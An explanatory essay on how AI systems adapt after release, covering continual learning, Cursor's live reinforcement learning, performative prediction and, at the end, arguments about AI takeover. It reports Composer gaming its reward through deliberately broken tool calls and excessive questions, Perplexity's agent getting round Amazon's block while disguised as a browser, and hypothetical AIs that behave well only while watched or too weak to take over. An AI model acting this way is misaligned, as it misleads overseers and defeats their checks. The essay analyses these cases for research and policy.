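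Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November 2026. These scores may depend on each company's own context management, so they may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Smaller models are still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that come with worked examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Being good at inferring a rule from examples doesn't seem to be enough when the agent has to produce the examples by acting.

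These results are strong evidence that a trained network can handle rules it has never met. But ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. If pressing a button opens a door in one of these games, a single press reveals the rule. In the real world, an action often only changes how likely an outcome is. Suppose that landlords grant a discount to 30% of guests who ask in one way and to 20% of those who ask in another. Detecting that difference takes about 290 trials with each wording, more than any ordinary session allows.

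The rules also stay the same during a game, so an agent rarely has to notice that something it learned earlier is no longer true. A wasted move only slightly reduces its efficiency. Developers had known the format since March and could have generated similar games for practice, so the type of game may have been familiar to the models even though the individual games were new. A high score is therefore better evidence that an agent can adapt to small worlds with discoverable rules than that it can adapt to a new job.

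### What goes wrong when the weights keep changing

A model loses what it learned in its context when the session ends, unless someone stores it. Updating the weights makes the learning last, but the same weights serve many skills, so an update that improves one can damage another. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as *catastrophic forgetting*, in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first set of sums as it learned the second.

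The usual remedy is to mix old examples into new training, as the Apple researchers did with old web pages. The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with imitation of written examples. When both methods had taught a model a new task equally well, the model trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives sometimes, so it tends to find solutions close to the model's old behaviour and is bad at discovering rare ones.

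Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks using ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 categories of objects. In each task, the network learned to tell two categories apart, and they then tested it on new pictures of those two. They kept the weights from task to task, except for the output layer, which they reset each time.

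Accuracy was just under 90% on early tasks but had fallen to about 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network. The later pairs were no harder on average, and forgetting can't explain the drop because each test covered only the pair the network had just studied. The same problem appeared in reinforcement learning, with a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk while ground friction changed every two million steps. A standard method learned well at first and then got worse. Domain randomisation also varies friction, but only during one period of training, after which the weights stay fixed.

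Part of the explanation is that units in the network fall silent. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If that happens for every example, the usual update leaves its incoming weights unchanged, so it rarely recovers. Meanwhile, other weights grow large and the remaining units come to resemble each other. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a few steps to ordinary training:

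1. After each update, the program estimates how useful every hidden unit is, from the size of its output and of the weights that carry this output onwards.
2. Every so often, it picks one of the least useful units and gives it new random incoming weights.
3. It sets the outgoing weights of that unit to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, because a unit that has just started always looks useless.

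With this method, the network kept its accuracy over thousands of tasks. The program replaces very few units at a time, so most of the network stays the same. But it measures usefulness on recent data, so it may replace units that matter only for a rare old skill and make forgetting worse.

These networks were tiny compared with language models, and their tasks had little in common, so it is less clear whether a very large model loses plasticity over years of related updates. The collapse that Lewandowski and colleagues saw in their nonlinear network suggests that the problem isn't limited to photographs.

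### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

If models already learn well within a session, a developer can try to copy the result into the weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the essay in which Patel argues for learning after release, describes a method called *on-policy self-distillation*. One model plays both teacher and student:

1. The model works through a long session and learns something, for instance that a certain site shows its cleaning fee only on the last page.
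2. A copy without that session in its context, the student, attempts a similar task.
3. The teacher, which does have the session in its context, reads the student's attempt. At each token, it gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the possible next tokens.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

A common measure of the difference between them is:

D = Σₐ S(a) × ln( S(a) / T(a) )

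S(a) and T(a) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to choice a. For example, the agent can either open the last page before comparing prices or accept the first price it sees. If the teacher opens the page 90% of the time and the student 10%, D is about 1.76, and it falls to zero when their probabilities match. The student then checks for the fee without the old session in its context.

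This method needs no grader and gives feedback at every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. It also avoids training the model to recite the session word for word. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues used worked examples as the teacher's extra context. They reported that a model could learn several skills in turn with far less forgetting than under ordinary imitation.

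However, the student can only become as good as the teacher. If the model drew the wrong lesson from the session, training makes the mistake permanent. Patel also raises the technical problem that, once the student has made an error, the teacher can only comment on a path the teacher itself would never have taken. He mentions a possible fix, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

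A version of the idea is already used in training before release. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the code editor company Cursor credits the improvement in its latest coding agent to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. According to pueding, in *Cursor Composer 2.5*, one of these methods inserts a short hint at the point in a long attempt where the agent went wrong. The model with the hint then acts as teacher for the model without it. In an attempt of more than 100,000 tokens, a single score at the end gives very little information about any one decision, and the hint directs the correction to where the mistake occurred.

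In his essay, Patel also suggests what he calls dreaming, in which a model builds its own simulation of what it has encountered at work and practises there. He cites as a precedent EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play by running many imagined games for each real step. He considers the idea speculative, since an office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game. Dreaming would also raise again the question of how accurate a simulation has to be, because the model would be building one itself.

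### Products that learn from their users

Cursor has gone further than most companies in training on live use. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

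0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Each update needs data from the current version of the model, because the method assumes that the policy being improved also chose the actions. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time.

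The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions people didn't want. That is useful to a programmer but a much smaller achievement than learning a new skill.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the main reason for it is that users are hard to simulate. Composer's ordinary training environments reproduce the computer well but not the person directing the work. The new system collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and checks the updated model on a set of tests before release. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

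Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains, which Cursor reported itself, are modest for so much data. But Composer had already trained extensively in artificial environments, so most of the easy improvements may have been made by then.

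Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor responded by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking the user questions instead of writing code. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward did not discourage asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward formula.

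Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users complain when the work isn't done. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which a programmer sees at once. It's less convincing for faults that users don't notice, such as code that works but will be hard to maintain. In both of Cursor's examples, people had to find the problem and rewrite the reward, so the system did not correct itself.

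GitHub had a related problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. It had optimised for the share of suggestions that users accepted, then realised that this could favour many short, simple ones. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. For another Copilot feature, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, has its own engineers use them, and tests the most promising on a small share of real requests. This is slower than Cursor's cycle, but it gives people more time to notice problems that the metrics don't measure.

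For more personal uses, Interconnects doubts that such learning is desirable. Feeds such as TikTok's already learn this way, adjusting within minutes to what keeps someone watching. A more capable model with access to private conversations could do this far more effectively. The newsletter prefers a memory of past chats, which lets a model avoid repeating a mistake without changing its weights, or models that learn on the user's own device.

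### Matching the method to the change

How quickly a method can adapt to a change depends partly on how much feedback it needs. If an update needs N pieces of feedback and users supply r a day, collecting enough takes N/r days. The update is worth making only if the change lasts longer than that. Suppose N is a million and each request supplies one piece of feedback. A product with 400 million relevant requests a day collects enough in under four minutes, so the only significant delay is the time needed to release a new version. A firm whose staff make 10,000 requests a day would need 100 days to teach a model the firm's habits.

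Live training of the weights therefore suits changes that affect many users in the same way and show up quickly in what they do, such as a new fashion in programming. It is a poor way to learn one firm's procedures. Putting those in the context works much better, because a model can pick up a rule from one example or one page of instructions. Given the results on ARC-AGI-3, current models can probably also infer such rules by experiment if the rules are consistent and mistakes do little harm. If a firm's procedures eventually no longer fit in the context, self-distillation might move them into the weights, but that method has much less of a track record in real products.

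For public changes, such as a new law or a new version of a software library, an agent needs search first and retraining later. With search, it can look up a rule on the day the rule takes effect. Retraining makes it more likely to remember that there is something to check. An agent needs less search and retraining to handle redesigned websites, because if it can read an unfamiliar page, it will usually find a button that has moved.

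The hardest changes to adapt to are those that give no sign when the agent acts. If an insurer quietly stops covering a type of booking, the agent sees a normal page, the user is satisfied, and the first complaint may arrive months later. Until then, in-context adaptation can't help because the context contains no sign of the change, and live training rewards the mistake. People can still trace such a failure and repair the system, as Waymo's engineers did after the power cut in San Francisco, but only after the failure has done some harm.

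## What happens when AI changes the world it was trained for

An AI system causes some of the changes it encounters after release. For example, a popular booking agent fills up the flats it tends to choose. The developer could not have copied such effects into Staynb, the practice version of Airbnb, because they had not happened yet.

This is the basis of an argument that no environment built in advance can contain the effects of the system trained in it. The builder would have to know how the world will react to the finished policy, which doesn't exist until after training. The builder can include reactions to last year's agent, which helps as long as the new agent behaves much like the old one. In the formula for the goal in use, the share q(e; t, π) depends on the policy π, which training changes.

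The argument doesn't rule out such an environment in principle, because a builder who knew how the world would react to every possible policy could include those reactions in training. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a developer who could simulate the reaction well enough could train a nearly optimal model without interacting with the real world. Self-play in Go is similar, since a copy of the agent supplies the opponent's reactions. The argument therefore depends on how much anyone can know about reactions that haven't happened yet, which is an old problem in economics.

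### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* described this problem in the models that governments used to compare economic policies. Such a model forecasts the next state of the economy from its current state, the government's actions and fixed numbers estimated from past data, such as how much of an extra dollar people spend. Economists used the model as a simulator by running it under each policy.

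Lucas objected that these numbers don't stay fixed. They summarise decisions that people and firms make based partly on what they expect the government to do. When a new policy changes those expectations, the numbers change too.

His best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose output rises by 0.5% for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. In years when people expect 2%, the data will show that 4% inflation goes with 1% more output. A government might take this for a permanent trade-off and keep inflation at 4%, but it will get the extra output only until people come to expect 4%.

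The effect can be large. Lucas calculated that a tax credit for buying equipment could stimulate about seven times as much investment when firms expected it to come and go as when they expected it to be permanent. A credit that is about to end gives firms a reason to buy now. Under more realistic assumptions, with the credit absent for five years on average and then available for one, the ratio was about 4.5.

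Lucas also argued that a model can be good at short-term forecasts and still be useless for comparing policies. Training environments can have the same weakness. A simulator might reproduce last year's customer behavior almost perfectly and still mispredict how customers will treat a new kind of agent. Checking the simulator against recordings won't reveal this, because the recorded customers weren't dealing with the new agent.

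He thought that if a government follows a fixed rule that people know and understand, economists still have some chance of estimating from past data how behaviour varies with the rule. He thought no model could predict the effects of improvised, unannounced policies. By the same reasoning, people's reactions to an agent with stable, published rules should be easier to predict than their reactions to one that its developer changes every few weeks.

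### Predictions that change what they predict

In Lucas's examples, people react because they form expectations about policy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) developed a theory that doesn't depend on why the world reacts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

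The theory is built on a *distribution map*, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that the world produces once that model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a piece of data z, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because they affect both how well the model fits the data and which data arrive. This gives two standards for a good model. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this model causes, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, each judged on the data it causes itself.

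Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a known feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, while the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. The number μ is the coin's original bias, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence on the toss. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the results are:

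| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = +1 | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before release | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right. The optimal model, which is optimal only by the loss the developer chose, is off by almost seven percentage points. Its average error is still lower because its exaggerated predictions push the coin further towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If the tosses were people's choices, the optimal model would make people more predictable, which few of them would want.

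### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows when this works. Suppose a rental site forecasts the average nightly price of a flat, in hundreds of dollars, and landlords partly follow the forecast. When the site predicts θ, prices average 1 + eθ. In each round, the site replaces its forecast with the average price it has just observed:

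| Round | Forecast if e = 0.5 | Forecast if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 113.33 |

With e = 0.5, each round halves the forecast's distance from 2, the value at which it comes true (1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2). With e = 1.5, each error is 1.5 times the previous one, and the forecast grows without limit. In both cases, every new forecast fits the latest data exactly, so checking it against those data would not show which case applies to the site.

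Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that refitting converges to a single stable model if the sensitivity of the data is below γ/β. Sensitivity is the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Retraining settles down if the data reacts weakly enough to the model, and the loss rises sharply enough away from the best fit, for each correction to be smaller than the last. In the rental example, γ equals β, so the limit is 1.

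The condition fails when a small change in a forecast can cause a large change in how people act. Suppose a traffic app warns of a jam whenever its forecast puts the chance of one at 50% or more. Drivers stay away and the road is clear if it gives a warning, but they all come and block the road if it doesn't. No forecast is stable, so an app that refits its forecast to the latest day will alternate forever between a 100% and a 0% chance of a jam.

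Farina and Perdomo (2026) found a way around this problem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They consider learners with *no regret*, whose average loss over many rounds ends up almost no higher than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, whatever data arrive. Suppose the developer keeps all the models such a learner has produced and picks one at random for each use. If the loss is bounded, this mixture is stable, meaning that no fixed model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture causes. This holds however the world reacts, even if a small change in the model causes a large change in the data. In the traffic example, an app that refits to all past days instead of only the latest one ends up with forecasts close to 50%, and a mixture of them is stable.

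The result covers several common methods, including gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps that reduce its loss. But the no-regret guarantees that Farina and Perdomo use for gradient descent require a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl. Large neural networks don't have a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't directly show that retraining a language model is stable.

A stable model can also be the least accurate one available. Suppose the rental site with e = 1.5 limits its forecasts to between 0 and 10. Refitting then stops at 10. Prices average 16, but the model is stable because 10 is the closest forecast the site allows. Its squared error is 36, the largest that any permitted forecast would produce. The best permitted forecast is 0, with a squared error of 1, but prices would then average 1, so refitting would move the forecast to 1. Farina and Perdomo note that earlier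 work had found other cases in which the stable solution is the worst one, and they consider it an important open question when stable solutions are also good.

A stable model can also be accurate and harmful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will count as correct. In a contrasting example, a hospital predicts which patients will have to return soon after discharge and gives them extra care. If the care works, they don't return, and the prediction looks wrong. Naive retraining could then lower their risk scores, and the hospital could stop giving them the care that had kept them well.

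### Agents that act on a reacting world

The theory described so far covers models that make predictions, but an agent's actions can change the world more directly. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) model a setting where an agent's policy affects both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens after each action. They mention self-driving cars, whose presence may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

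Their simplest example has two actions, which could stand for sending guests to hotel A or hotel B. If the agent sends a share θ of its guests to A, each booking at A is worth ½ − εθ and each booking at B is worth ½ + εθ. B might improve its offers when it loses guests, for example, while A becomes complacent. An agent that retrains on the latest results will send everyone to B, because bookings there are worth more. Bookings at both hotels are then worth ½, so further retraining gives no reason to change the policy, which makes it stable.

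The best policy sends a quarter of the guests to A. With ε = 0.2, a booking at B is then worth 0.55 and one at A 0.45, for an average of 0.525. To get this higher average, the agent has to keep booking some guests at A even though B looks better for them. This raises a question of loyalty that isn't visible in the average, because the guests at A get a worse booking so that the others get a better one.

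Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the learner is strongly penalised for concentrating on a few actions. But the penalty their condition requires is much larger than a developer could accept. With ten possible situations, a sensitivity of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, and a reward ten steps ahead counting for about a third of an immediate one, the formula requires a penalty weight of almost two million. If rewards are around 1 per step, the penalty would outweigh them so heavily that the agent would hardly respond to them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

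An agent also learns about the changed world only from the actions it takes under its current policy. If it sends everyone to B, it doesn't find out how A would treat guests now. This is the exploration problem again, made harder because old observations of A go out of date.

Most people adjust to a new policy gradually. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies environments that depend partly on their own previous state, such as the users of a recommender system or chatbot who slowly get used to a new version. A developer who retrains after a day would train on data from users who are still adjusting. One remedy in the paper is to deploy the same policy several times before retraining. The paper still aims for a stable policy rather than the best one, as did all the earlier extensions that *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative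 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews.

### People and programs that adapt

People sometimes change their behaviour to get a better decision from a system, which creates a problem researchers call *strategic classification*. Suppose a booking agent has learned that listings containing the word "quiet" get fewer complaints. Once landlords notice, they add the word to listings on noisy streets too, and it no longer predicts fewer complaints. Retraining will teach the agent to ignore the word, but landlords will then look for another one.

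Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining in a simulated version of this contest. They used real records of about 18,000 loan applicants and assumed that applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, without changing their actual chance of default. Retraining reached a stable model when applicants reacted weakly, but the model kept oscillating when they reacted strongly. Because a formula determined the applicants' reactions, the experiment illustrates the theory but does not measure how real applicants behave.

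When several systems are learning, each is part of the world the others must adapt to. Earlier theory guaranteed that they would settle down only if their combined influence was small. For one system alone, its sensitivity times β/γ must be below 1. For several, the square root of the sum of the squares of these values must be below 1. If each system has a value of 0.3, the guarantee covers 11 of them but not 12. Farina and Perdomo remove this limit for systems that all use no-regret methods. A joint mixture of the systems' past models is then stable, meaning that no system could do better by switching to a fixed model on its own. The systems may still all be worse off than they could be, and so may the people who deal with them.

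In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a real runaway loop on Amazon, where two sellers were offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the higher one peaked at over $23 million. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller's price had been fixed. These programs did not learn, but the mechanism is the same as in the forecasts with e = 1.5.

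Pricing programs that adapt to each other can also settle on prices that are bad for customers. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there around 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns. This suggests that testing the software at one station would have missed its main effect.

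### Telling a reaction from ordinary change

When a system's data change after release, the cause may be the system or something unrelated, such as the season. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose an experiment to tell these causes apart. The operator divides incoming cases into groups and gives each group a fixed prediction for a while, whatever the model would have predicted. Then the operator swaps the predictions and checks whether the prediction a group receives affects how common its cases become. A seasonal change would affect the groups regardless of the swap.

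The method worked well on artificial data and on real data to which the researchers had added simulated reactions. In tests without any reaction, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. It also requires the operator to deliberately make some wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable for medical decisions but might be fine for ranking search results. The researchers knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected such a reaction, so evidence for much of the theory is still lacking.

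Some reactions are nevertheless well documented. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. The comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the fall. The fall also leaves later models with fewer new human answers to learn from.

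Website owners have also reacted to AI by restricting access to their text. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the rules that websites set for automated visitors. Within about a year, more than a quarter of the text from the most important actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training collection, had become off limits to AI crawlers. It is fairly clear that AI caused the change here, because many of the rules name AI companies' crawlers.

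The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity involves agents instead of crawlers, and shows how quickly each side can respond to the other. In its complaint, Amazon alleged that it blocked Perplexity's shopping agent in August 2025, and that Perplexity updated its software to get around the block within a day. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. A training environment built in July 2025 could have included a shop that blocks agents, but its builders would have had to guess how the block would work and what would happen next.

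In programming, agents change the code that later agents will work on. Hao He and colleagues (2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted the Cursor editor with similar projects that had not. Adopters produced much more code at first, but this gain soon faded, while the code remained more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checks. The analysis suggests that these problems then slowed the projects down. A training environment that ends when the tests pass doesn't include this later slowdown.

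AI can also change how people review each other's work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer project curl, announced in January 2026 that the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws because worthless AI-written reports had taken up much of its reviewers' time. This is only one project's decision, but it suggests that an agent trained to submit reports to patient reviewers may later face stricter rules or have no one to review its reports.

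There is less evidence on how sellers adapt to AI customers. In 2025, Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI models shop on an imitation website. Small changes to a product's description, tailored to how the models chose products, could substantially increase its share of purchases. Sellers would therefore have a motive to write for AI agents, but the experiment didn't measure how many real sellers do so or whether customers end up with worse products. Landlords could plausibly rewrite their listings for booking agents too, but this is still conjecture.

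### Models trained on the output of other models

Language models learn from text, and they now write a growing part of it. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were processed with a language model. They based this estimate on sudden jumps in the frequency of words that models overuse, such as "delves". The real share may be higher, because this test can miss some processed text.

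In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that training each new model on the output of the last can cause *model collapse*. The models first lose rare content from the original data, then produce increasingly distorted text. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. After several generations, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

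Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and that each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of those sentences mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about the bird. Real training sets are much larger, but some of the facts in them are also much rarer, so they can still be lost this way.

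However, this experiment replaced the old data in every generation, which developers have no reason to do. In Shumailov and colleagues' own tests, the damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to all the earlier data, and their text, image and molecule models did not collapse. In a simple mathematical model, the error from noisy data grows to 100 times its initial size after 100 generations if new data replace old data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial size if the data accumulate.

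The reply is convincing about collapse, because developers can keep text from before 2022. But that archive doesn't cover later events, so a model has to rely on recent text for those, and some of that text is machine-written. If many articles repeat the same model's mistake about a new law, keeping old articles won't correct it. The more practical risk is therefore a shortage of independent information about recent changes, especially where people have stopped publishing what they know.

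Machine-written text isn't always harmful in training. Developers deliberately train models on worked solutions that other models wrote, after checking that the answers are right. The check adds information that the model's output lacked, such as the result of running a program. Machine-written text on the web usually gets a weaker check, though people tend to share useful answers more than useless ones.

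### A situation that nobody can rehearse

In most of these cases, people can observe the reaction and correct the system. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue that people will lose this ability once an AI can overpower humanity. Until then, developers can retrain a badly behaved system or switch it off. After that, the system could prevent them from doing either, so their methods would have to work the first time.

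No test can fully reproduce a real chance to take over. A capable AI may notice that a simulated chance is fake, and if the chance were real, the test would be the event the developer needed to prepare for. An AI that behaves well in training may therefore care about what its makers want, or it may behave well because misbehaving wouldn't benefit it while they are in control. Both lead to the same scores, as the two goals in CoinRun did before the researchers moved the coin.

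Yudkowsky and Soares think a powerful AI could betray its makers without having planned to from the start. They compare this to human taste. People evolved to like sweet food when sweetness was a good sign of energy. They later invented sweeteners with no energy in them, and many people enjoy those too. Their liking for sweetness hadn't changed, but human intelligence had added options that didn't exist in the environment where that liking evolved. A powerful AI could likewise create options that its training never included, and might prefer some of them to anything its makers intended.

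Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the task to launching a space probe. Engineers test every part on the ground, but the probe can still fail in space, where nobody can repair it. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because engineers have launched many probes and learned from the lost ones, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failure with superintelligent AI to leave no one to learn from it.

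Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn useful things beforehand. He expected weaker systems to deceive people, exploit graders and resist correction in some circumstances, which would let researchers study why this happens and which remedies work. On this view, the stakes of the first critical attempt are new, but some of the factors that determine how the AI behaves are not.

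Gradual deployment is one way to use this. A company could let an agent spend $100 without approval, then $1,000, then $10,000, and study the effects at each step, including how customers and competitors respond, before going further. According to the theory of performative prediction, each step helps predict the effects of the next if small changes in the system cause small changes in the world. If the reaction jumps at a threshold, as it does with the traffic warnings, a hundred smooth steps may be little help in predicting the effects of the step that crosses it. If an AI behaves well only while it is too weak to overpower its makers, gaining that ability would be such a threshold.

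Smaller opportunities to misbehave can reveal some of these AIs earlier. An agent that can't conquer the world may still be able to delete a record of its mistake, copy a password or give itself more access to a company's computers. These opportunities are real, so the developer doesn't have to fake them, and the damage can stay small. An AI that takes them has shown how it behaves when it thinks it can get away with something. But a patient AI might ignore small gains to protect a better opportunity later, and a record of good conduct can't rule that out.

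The remaining reply is that training can produce general dispositions that last when circumstances change. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic mostly favours teaching good values and judgement over strict rules, partly because it expects values and judgement to carry over better to new situations. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that narrow training can affect a model's broad character. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, it gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

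The experiment suggests that a model learns something about what kind of assistant it is, as well as which answers score well. This makes it more plausible that good dispositions could extend to situations training never included. It also shows that dispositions can change in ways developers didn't intend, since the researchers had not set out to produce the hostile answers. None of the questions gave the model any real power, so the result can't show how a disposition holds up when the model could gain enormously by acting against it.

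Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can fully rehearse the situation in which an AI could take over. They also claim that an AI's earlier good conduct probably won't carry over to that situation. Whether they are right about this depends on how abruptly AI gains power and on whether the good conduct comes from the AI's values or from its lack of opportunity. If power grows slowly across many systems that people can inspect, developers will see many of the intermediate failures and have time to respond, but if one system gains power within weeks, most of the evidence will come from models that never had the chance to take over. Better methods for reading a network's reasons from its internal workings would help in both cases, because they could distinguish good values from lack of opportunity without giving the AI a real chance to take over.
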